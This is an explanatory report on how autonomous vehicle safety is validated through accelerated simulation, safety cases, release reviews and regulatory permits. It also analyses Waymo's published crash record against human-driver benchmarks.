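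*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that changes normal traffic as little as possible. At each moment, the method multiplies how often human drivers make each manoeuvre by its estimated chance of causing a crash with the tested car. It adds up the results for each vehicle and makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest total. This changed less than 2 percent of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

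Researchers tested two simple driving programs on a simulated highway, one based on standard traffic formulas and the other trained by trial and error. The other drivers in the simulation copied the behaviour of real drivers recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when another vehicle does something dangerous. They used only the critical moments for training, discarding more than 99 percent of the steps. Besides running simulations, they tested a real Lincoln, using an earlier version of the Autoware driving software, on two empty tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic.

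The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

| Experiment | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulated highway, formula-based program | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021, simulated highway, trained program | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| 2023, simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
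| 2023, simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The 2023 paper bases its claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster on these results. The simulated comparison is convincing within the simulation, because the researchers ran 234 million ordinary tests on the two-lane highway and the accelerated tests gave the same crash rate within the stated precision. The track comparison is weaker because the figure of 21 million ordinary tests comes from a formula, and nobody drove them. The track results therefore show that the estimate settled quickly, but not that it was right.

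With one of the 2023 training methods, a bad q looked like a good one. The network caused more and more crashes as it trained, which seemed to be progress, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they could compare the result with ordinary simulation. A developer testing a very safe car might not have that comparison.

The experiments also left out many of the situations in which real driverless cars have failed. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. The 2021 data came only from dry highways in daylight. An accelerated test of this kind could run for years without including a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic.

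The other half of the 2026 assessment uses the same approach. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's urban test track, with an estimated crash rate of one every 332 miles, compared with about one every 333,000 miles for human drivers. The laps also exposed specific faults, which may be more useful than the rate. The software got stuck in the roundabout, a fault Autoware's developers have since fixed. It also stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going.

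An estimate with the required precision takes about 30 crashes in ordinary tests, so the 2023 track test's figure of 21 million tests implies one crash every 700,000 tests on the urban track, which was also at Mcity. If each test covered at least half a mile, Autoware's crash rate was more than 1,000 times lower than in the 2026 assessment. The later study used a newer version of Autoware and a different model of traffic, so either estimate could be right for its own set-up, but they can't both describe how Autoware would do on a real city street.

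### Simulated drivers and simulated sensors

Many simulations add random variation to each driver's behaviour, often drawn from a bell curve. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* reports that extreme accelerations and other large deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common in the recorded data as the fitted bell curves predicted.

The researchers then simulated highway traffic. Drivers based on the bell curve had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate of about two per million miles, they would have had about 71. A driverless car surrounded by such drivers would rarely have to respond to a dangerous mistake, so it would look safer than it is. Drivers based on the heavier-tailed power law had 3.1 crashes per million miles.

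The study treats the second figure as consistent with reality, but its reported statistics imply that this figure comes from only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles. With so few crashes, the simulated rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The evidence against the bell curve is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the power law.

Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjust these chances until the mix of crash types resembles that in real records. Their simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. This agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the adjustment was meant to match crash records. A better test would be whether the same drivers produce the right crash rate in a city whose records were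 not used in the adjustment.

Simulated drivers can also crash too often, and a driverless car may then look dangerous only because the drivers around it are reckless. Even when the total number of crashes is realistic, the mix of crash types may not be. If nearly all the simulated crashes are rear-end collisions, the test provides little evidence about how the car handles drivers who run red lights.

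Perfect sensor data hides other failures. For example, a simulator that fed Elaine Herzberg's true position and speed to Uber's planner would have hidden the tracking fault in Uber's software. Kusano and colleagues therefore prefer sensor data from real track runs, though Waymo uses fully synthetic data when a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage. They also slow down the software in simulation to match computing delays in a real car.

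### Learned world simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to the car's actions. Some world models also generate the camera images or lidar data that the car would receive, so a developer can test perception and planning together without building every street and vehicle by hand. Waymo introduced a world model in 2026. World models can also produce synthetic training data, but simulations used for safety tests need to be more realistic than those used for training.

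World models usually generate a scene by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. A 20-second test at ten frames a second requires 200 successive predictions, so small errors can accumulate. In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) list this drift among the main problems, along with invented objects or events. They also warn that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving.

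A generated video might, for example, show a convincing wet road but give the tyres too much grip. If the simulated car brakes from 45 mph at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 34 metres. If the real road allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 51 metres. The simulation would then show the car stopping in time for a pedestrian 40 metres away when a real car would not.

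World models also learn from recorded driving, which contains few floods or rolling roadblocks. They may still generate such scenes by combining what they have learned, and this could help engineers find failures that nobody had thought of. But if the car crashes in a generated scene, the engineers have found a weakness without learning the probability p of that scene on real roads.

### Checking a simulator against the road

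The most direct way to check a simulation is to run the same test on a track. Before each new start of driverless operation, Waymo recreates about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies. A safety driver in the car lets the software continue even if the car is about to hit a dummy. Waymo requires the simulation to have at least as many collisions as the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, which means the simulation does not overstate how well the car brakes.

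This is a sensible check, but it compares totals, so a simulator could miss three real collisions, predict four that did not happen and still pass. Even if all 70 pairs agreed, the 3/n rule would allow disagreement in about 4 percent of similar scenarios. The check also excludes high-speed crashes between vehicles, because those are too dangerous to stage.

Waymo also ran its whole set of tests about ten times with the same software, and the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5 percent. This consistency makes it easier to compare releases, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator with the wrong tyre grip could be just as consistent.

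Developers can check predictions on public roads too. Before releasing a new version, they could record how often the simulator predicts it will brake hard, then compare that rate with the first days of driving. If the predicted rate were one hard brake every 1,000 miles, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 96,000 miles, or roughly four hours for a fleet of Waymo's size. A large error would be a clear warning that the simulator is unreliable. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence about crashes, because a simulator can predict everyday braking accurately and still be wrong about rare events.

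### What still needs real miles

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposed ways to reduce road testing. They found substantial gaps in all of them and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. In a 2020 account of its methods, Waymo similarly said that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready.

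Accelerated tests still need real driving to measure how common each situation is. If red-light runners in the worked example were twice as common as the tester believed, the crash rate would be 30 per million miles instead of 20, however carefully the tester ran the simulation. But counting situations takes much less driving than waiting for crashes. If a situation occurs every 10,000 miles, estimating its frequency to within 20 percent takes about 960,000 miles. Measuring a death rate to the same precision takes billions of miles, so simulation saves the most driving there. The saving is smaller for rarer situations, because one that occurs every 10 million miles would still take 960 million miles to measure.

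Real driving is also the main way to find situations missing from both the library and q. ISO 21448, the safety standard that Betschinske and colleagues analysed, requires developers to address both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. It recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods.

Some failures appear only when many driverless cars are on a city's roads. A simulation of one car at a dark intersection would not have revealed the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut.

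## Deciding when to remove the safety driver

Road miles, track tests and simulations each cover only part of the risk, so somebody has to combine them and decide whether the car can drive with nobody ready to take over. Developers increasingly set out this reasoning in a safety case, which consists of claims about the car, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. The claims form a tree. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe within its operating limits, and each branch supports part of it.

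### One branch of a safety case

Suppose one branch supports the claim that the car yields to emergency vehicles. That wording is too vague to test, because a car that blocks an ambulance for a minute and then moves over has arguably yielded. In a testable version, when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, the car clears its path within ten seconds in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters, and within two minutes in the rest. (All the numbers in this branch are invented.)

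The argument is that the car will make way for an ambulance if it notices the ambulance in time, predicts its route and finds somewhere to go, and if a person can quickly move a car that gets stuck. To have ten seconds' warning of an ambulance travelling at 45 mph, a car waiting at a red light has to notice it from 200 metres away. A car driving ahead of the ambulance at 25 mph needs only 90 metres, but one coming towards it at that speed needs about 310. Buildings or trucks will often hide an ambulance at these distances, so the argument depends partly on the car's microphones picking up the siren.

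| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices the vehicle in time | Sirens played at measured distances on a closed track | Echoes between tall buildings, unfamiliar sirens in a new city |
| It predicts the vehicle's route | New software rerun on recorded encounters | Ambulances on the wrong side of the road |
| It moves out of the way | Simulations, and 3,000 road encounters without a failure | Safety drivers may have stepped in before the car had to act |
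| A person can move a stuck car within two minutes | Timed drills with fire crews | Many stuck cars at once, or no phone signal |

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a failure are just enough to support a success rate of at least 999 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If a test car meets an emergency vehicle every 500 miles, it takes 1.5 million miles to collect that many encounters. A developer with fewer miles has to rely more on simulation, and then also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate.

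Doubts also add up. If the developer is 95 percent confident in each of the four smaller claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 81 percent confident that all four are true. Several kinds of evidence for one claim help, unless they share a weakness. If the track tests and the simulator both use sirens recorded in Phoenix, neither will reveal a problem with sirens in London.

The developer should also decide in advance what result in service would refute the claim. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 8,000 encounters, and the claim allows cars to fail to clear the path within ten seconds in eight of them. A fleet that just met the claim would have 16 or more such failures in a week less than 1 percent of the time, so the developer could commit to restricting its cars if the count reached 16. Even one fire department report of a blocked engine that the developer's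 monitoring missed would show that the weekly count is unreliable.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It requires a developer to make a safety case for the complete system, including maintenance and software updates, and to have someone independent assess it. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements, like the weekly count above, that can show after release that a claim is false. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage, so conforming to it is evidence of a thorough argument, but the car's failure rate still depends on the target the developer chose.

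ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether the system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether a system that meets them is safe in real traffic. A car could pass every test of yielding to ambulances approaching from behind and still fail validation because nobody wrote a requirement for ambulances coming the wrong way.

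Liu and colleagues, who tested Autoware with a driving exam, argue that existing standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and neglect how it behaves among other road users. That criticism seems too harsh on UL 4600, since a safety case can include claims about behaviour, as the emergency-vehicle branch does. But the standard leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

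*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo staff, is the fullest public account of a company's release decision. It lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is, and how much harm it could do |
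| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by others, compared with a reference driver such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic laws |
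| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| Risk management | Open safety issues, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems in service that may require suspending some or all rides |

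The high-severity assessment comes closest to measuring the long tail, because Good's method estimates the number of unseen dangerous situations from the rate at which new ones turn up.

Each method has a responsible specialist, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's safety board decides. The board approves the targets before the review starts. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number, so the final step is a judgement. No criterion takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past. This flexibility is reasonable when the measurements are imperfect, but it could lead to a weak result in one area being overlooked because results in another are strong.

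The board decides both whether and how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, give some cities fewer miles than others, or update the cars gradually. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes harm once every 100,000 miles on average. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week all had the update, the fault would cause harm about 40 times in the first week. If only 5 percent of the fleet had it, the fault would cause harm about twice, which may be enough for the company to notice and stop the release. But at 5 percent, a fault that causes harm once every million miles would have an 82 percent chance of causing none that week, so the company would probably miss it. Gradual release therefore protects much better against common faults than against rare ones.

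Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies this analysis before any safety-relevant software update. The paper appeared about two months before the release that caused the school-bus violations. That release presumably passed the review, so the review missed a serious fault in a common situation. Waymo's monitoring caught the problem before any child was hurt, which supports the company's view that it has to keep assessing a release's safety after it enters service.

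### What each stage of release can reveal

Developers usually remove the safety driver partway through a sequence of stages. Each stage exposes more people to the car's mistakes, so developers need evidence from earlier stages to justify starting it.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | How the car handles staged hazards and deliberate faults, such as a dead sensor | Anything the testers didn't stage |
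| Public roads with a safety driver | Unplanned situations, and how often a person steps in | What would have happened without the person |
| Driverless, with staff as riders | Whether the car and remote staff can deal with a fault by themselves | Rare failures, and how strangers use the car |
| Driverless, with public riders | Passengers who fall ill, leave doors open or ask to stop somewhere unsafe | Hazards outside the current limits |
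| Wider limits and a larger fleet | Local hazards, and problems that involve many cars at once | Very rare deadly failures, until the mileage is large |

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* explains that removing the driver requires extra analysis of the risks this creates, including how the car responds to its own breakdowns. Waymo delays a step if the review doesn't establish that the car is ready.

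Removing the driver also creates risks that have little to do with driving. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. Staff riders are unlikely to expose this problem because they know the system and each other.

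Companies differ in whether they start carrying paying passengers before or after they remove the safety driver. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with a licensed driver in each of their 15 cars. This lets them learn about passengers before they remove the driver.

Completing a stage without a failure justifies only a limited expansion in the next one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 50,000 miles without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of driving the next 500,000 miles without one is 1 in 11. A company that wants to expand tenfold therefore needs strong evidence from the rest of its safety case.

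### Who gives permission

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall after a problem appears, but it doesn't approve the driving software beforehand. Unless a state requires a permit, the company decides when its car is ready.

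California does require permits. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules approved on April 28, 2026 require companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial service. Companies must drive 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later.

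Fifty test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would reach 50,000 miles in ten days. Even if none of them crashed, this would rule out only crash rates above about one every 17,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a crash. The mileage requirement mainly ensures that a company has some experience, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

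Other parts of the rules let officials check claims like the one about emergency vehicles. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules did not change.

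Britain requires more approvals before a car can carry passengers without a safety driver. Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme* lists approval of the vehicle, registration as self-driving under a 2018 law, and a passenger permit. The national government grants the permit, but for services in London it needs consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. TaxiPoint reports that the government's Vehicle Certification Agency assesses each application for safety.

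The permit scheme opened on May 15, 2026. By September, no operator had completed the first stage in London, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. Uber and Wayve used ordinary private-hire licences, which require a driver however good the software is. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that their cars still had drivers at the start of November. The government plans to bring the rest of its 2024 law on automated vehicles into force in the second half of 2027.

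The global rules adopted in June 2026 also rely on a safety case, which a government authority or designated assessor reviews. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* says that manufacturers must let auditors examine how they manage safety and must report serious incidents after release. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair said the rules depend more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

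The rules' legal effect differs between countries because the UN forum added them to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition, and each has to write the rules into its own law. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. But an official of the responsible UN working party, quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027, so they are probably not yet in force.

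### Objections, and the developers' replies

A developer that writes its own safety case may look for evidence that supports the answer it wants. Waymo says that certified safety experts lead a separate team that writes the case, and that another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This should catch many honest mistakes, but everyone involved still works for Waymo. A government reviewer is more independent, but can still miss what the company missed if they see only the company's own test results. Liu and colleagues' exam avoids that problem by testing the car from outside. It can't show whether the company has enough remote staff for a power cut, so a regulator would need to review the safety case as well.

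Outsiders also can't see most of the thresholds. Favarò and colleagues left out Waymo's numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measurements to use. That is a good reason not to present the targets as an industry standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish them as its own. Waymo says it sets or reconfirms its targets before each review, which would prevent it from lowering them to fit a disappointing result. It could make this easier to verify by giving the targets to a regulator in advance.

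Commercial pressure may affect the decision even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $100 million and remove a 2 percent chance of a crash that would cost it $2 billion. Waiting would save an expected $40 million, so the company would lose money by being careful, while the people who might be hurt would probably prefer it to wait. Developers can reply that a bad crash can destroy the whole business, as Cruise's did, and that they can limit a launch to fewer places. Both replies have some merit, but the threat of ruin works best against failures that a company considers likely, and the long tail consists of failures that each seem unlikely.

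A safety case that is sound in one place can also be weak in another. The London committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. Waymo's record is still relevant to London, but the company needs local tests to show which parts of it apply.

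### What to ask when a company says its car is ready

- **Where and when is it ready?** The answer should include the roads, speeds, hours, weather and number of cars.
- **Which software did the company test?** If it has changed since, there should be a reason to think the old results still apply.
- **What failure rate did the company choose beforehand?** It should state the kind of failure, the unit and the human drivers in the comparison.
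- **How much evidence supports the rate?** If the company reports no failures, the 3/n rule gives a quick check.
- **Who reviewed the safety case?** It matters who pays the reviewers, whether they saw the original data, and whether they could have stopped the release.
- **What happens when the car can't continue?** The plan should cover a lost connection and hundreds of cars stopping at once.
- **What is the most serious remaining doubt?** The company should be able to name it and explain why it is acceptable.
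- **What result would make the company take cars off the road?** A useful answer includes a number, the person who checks it and how quickly the cars would stop.

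## Checking the safety record after deployment

Once driverless cars are in service, their crash record can show whether the company was right to remove the safety driver. Waymo has the largest public record, with 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

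### From percentages back to counts

A percentage doesn't show how many crashes are behind it, but Waymo also publishes how many crashes its cars avoided. For serious crashes the figure is 55. Dividing it by the unrounded reduction of 94.82 percent gives the number expected from human drivers:

55 / 0.9482 = 58

Waymo's cars therefore had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes. Its intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count.

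| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 0.6 would have three or more just as rarely. Those averages are 15 percent and 1 percent of the expected 58, which gives the interval of 85 to 99 percent for the reduction.

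Besides chance, error can come from estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Without Waymo's adjustment for these crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82.

The count of serious crashes can also rise later. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report rates an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks the case "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's city figures imply only one serious crash around Phoenix, probably one that killed someone in Tempe in 2025, so the Scottsdale crash has probably not been counted. If the police report rates the driver's injury as serious enough,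 the total becomes four and the reduction becomes 93 percent.

The Machine Record lists at least four more crashes with reported serious or life-threatening injuries in Waymo's five areas between July and mid-November 2026. In each, a human driver hit the Waymo car. If police reports confirm all of these and the Scottsdale case, Waymo will have had eight serious crashes against about 74 expected, a reduction of 89 percent. That would still be a very good record, but a few more crashes can substantially change a figure based on only three.

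Waymo's safety figures combine all its software versions since 2020, but subtracting an older edition of the figures from the current one gives a simple check on recent driving. Through December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles and reported 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, also a reduction of 82 percent. In the next 100 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 64 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 361, so the reduction was again 82 percent. The implied number of serious crashes stayed at three, while the number expected for human drivers rose by 20. Waymo's crash record on city streets was therefore about as good in early 2026 as before, even while its cars were entering closed freeway lanes.

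### Why rear-end crashes improved least

Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes in which Waymo's car runs into the vehicle ahead and crashes in which it is hit from behind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, separated the two in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of about 50 million driverless miles. The study found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle from behind twice, when human drivers would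 have done so about 22 times. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, also against about 22 expected, but that 40 percent reduction was not quite statistically significant.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where it could do little to avoid being hit. But a couple of the rear-end crashes may have followed needless braking, including one in which the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Smoother braking and better choices about where to stop could probably prevent some of these crashes, even when the other driver is legally at fault.

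### What other analyses found

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. It found no statistically significant reduction in rear-end crashes, but the reduction is now significant, with nearly five times the mileage.

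Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo reports 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. When the comparison included only drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer brakes and airbags seem to explain little of the difference. Liability claims depend partly on who was to blame, so these figures favour a car that other drivers often hit.

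| Analysis | Driverless miles | Who did it | Source of human figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's public figures | 271.3 million | Waymo | State crash and mileage records | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates* | 56.7 million | Waymo researchers | State crash and mileage records | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | IIHS, with its own funding | State crash records and federal mileage | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
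| Second Swiss Re study | 25 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | Insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims |

These analyses overlap heavily, because the smaller ones cover miles that are also in Waymo's total. They test whether the result holds under a different method, but not whether it holds on new miles. All of them depend on Waymo for the mileage. The IIHS study is the most independent of the four, although Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers.

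IIHS began with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA, many of them duplicates. After removing the duplicates and cases such as scrapes in parking garages, the researchers had 736 crashes left. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

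| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Total | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means almost nothing, since it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, but the figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Human drivers probably crash more often on the dense streets that Waymo used, so 35 percent is likely an underestimate.

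The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the researchers counted 64, and they would have had to count 203 to erase Waymo's advantage. They also included every case they marked "maybe", which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The two comparisons used very different rates. IIHS compared 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo with 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo compared 0.67 with 3.77. IIHS removed minor Waymo crashes that people would not have reported, while Waymo added human crashes that nobody did report. These opposite corrections led to nearly the same reduction, which is good evidence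 that neither correction created it.

### What the record shows about deaths

At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher than the human rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Waymo would fall just short of that distance even if its record were free of deaths, which it is not.

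At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, as Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, recounts. That car was pushed into an empty Waymo.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn and letting a pedestrian cross. Another car then struck the fallen rider and drove off, according to Waymo's federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces.
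- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had seen him step into the road and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

The Dallas crash is outside both the period and the cities in Waymo's published comparison, which leaves two fatal crashes. This figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than people killed, so the IIHS data are a closer match than the three expected deaths. On the same kinds of road, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

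Two fatal crashes instead of six is a reduction of about two-thirds, but the 95 percent interval runs from 96 percent fewer to 21 percent more. The evidence somewhat favours Waymo but is not conclusive. The benchmark is also rough, since most of the human miles come from greater Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it counts fatal crashes among serious crashes instead of reporting them separately. It plans to test for a difference only after calculating that it has driven enough miles. This is sensible, because a company that checked every month and announced the first favourable result would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

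Waymo points out that its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted. In the company's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results make a large reduction in deaths plausible but don't prove it.

When Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that its cars were no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown so quickly that it has already driven nearly enough miles for a first answer.

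### Objections to the comparison

The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is still right about deaths. The claim is much harder to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, though several objections to the comparison with human drivers deserve an answer.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result and will publish one when it has enough.

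The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so careful drivers are a stricter standard. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, the number expected from human drivers would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's reduction would still be 90 percent. Halving the human rate in the IIHS study would cut the reduction from 68 percent to 37 percent, so Waymo's advantage over careful drivers is less certain for minor crashes.

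Professional drivers may be a tougher comparison. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller objects that one of the three Waymo crashes behind this figure was the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was standing still. Leaving it out would be unfair unless the New York figures also left out such crashes. The better objection is that three crashes are too few for a reliable estimate. Given chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, even before allowing for differences between New York and Waymo's cities. The researchers also noted discrepancies in New York's crash data, according to Gothamist.

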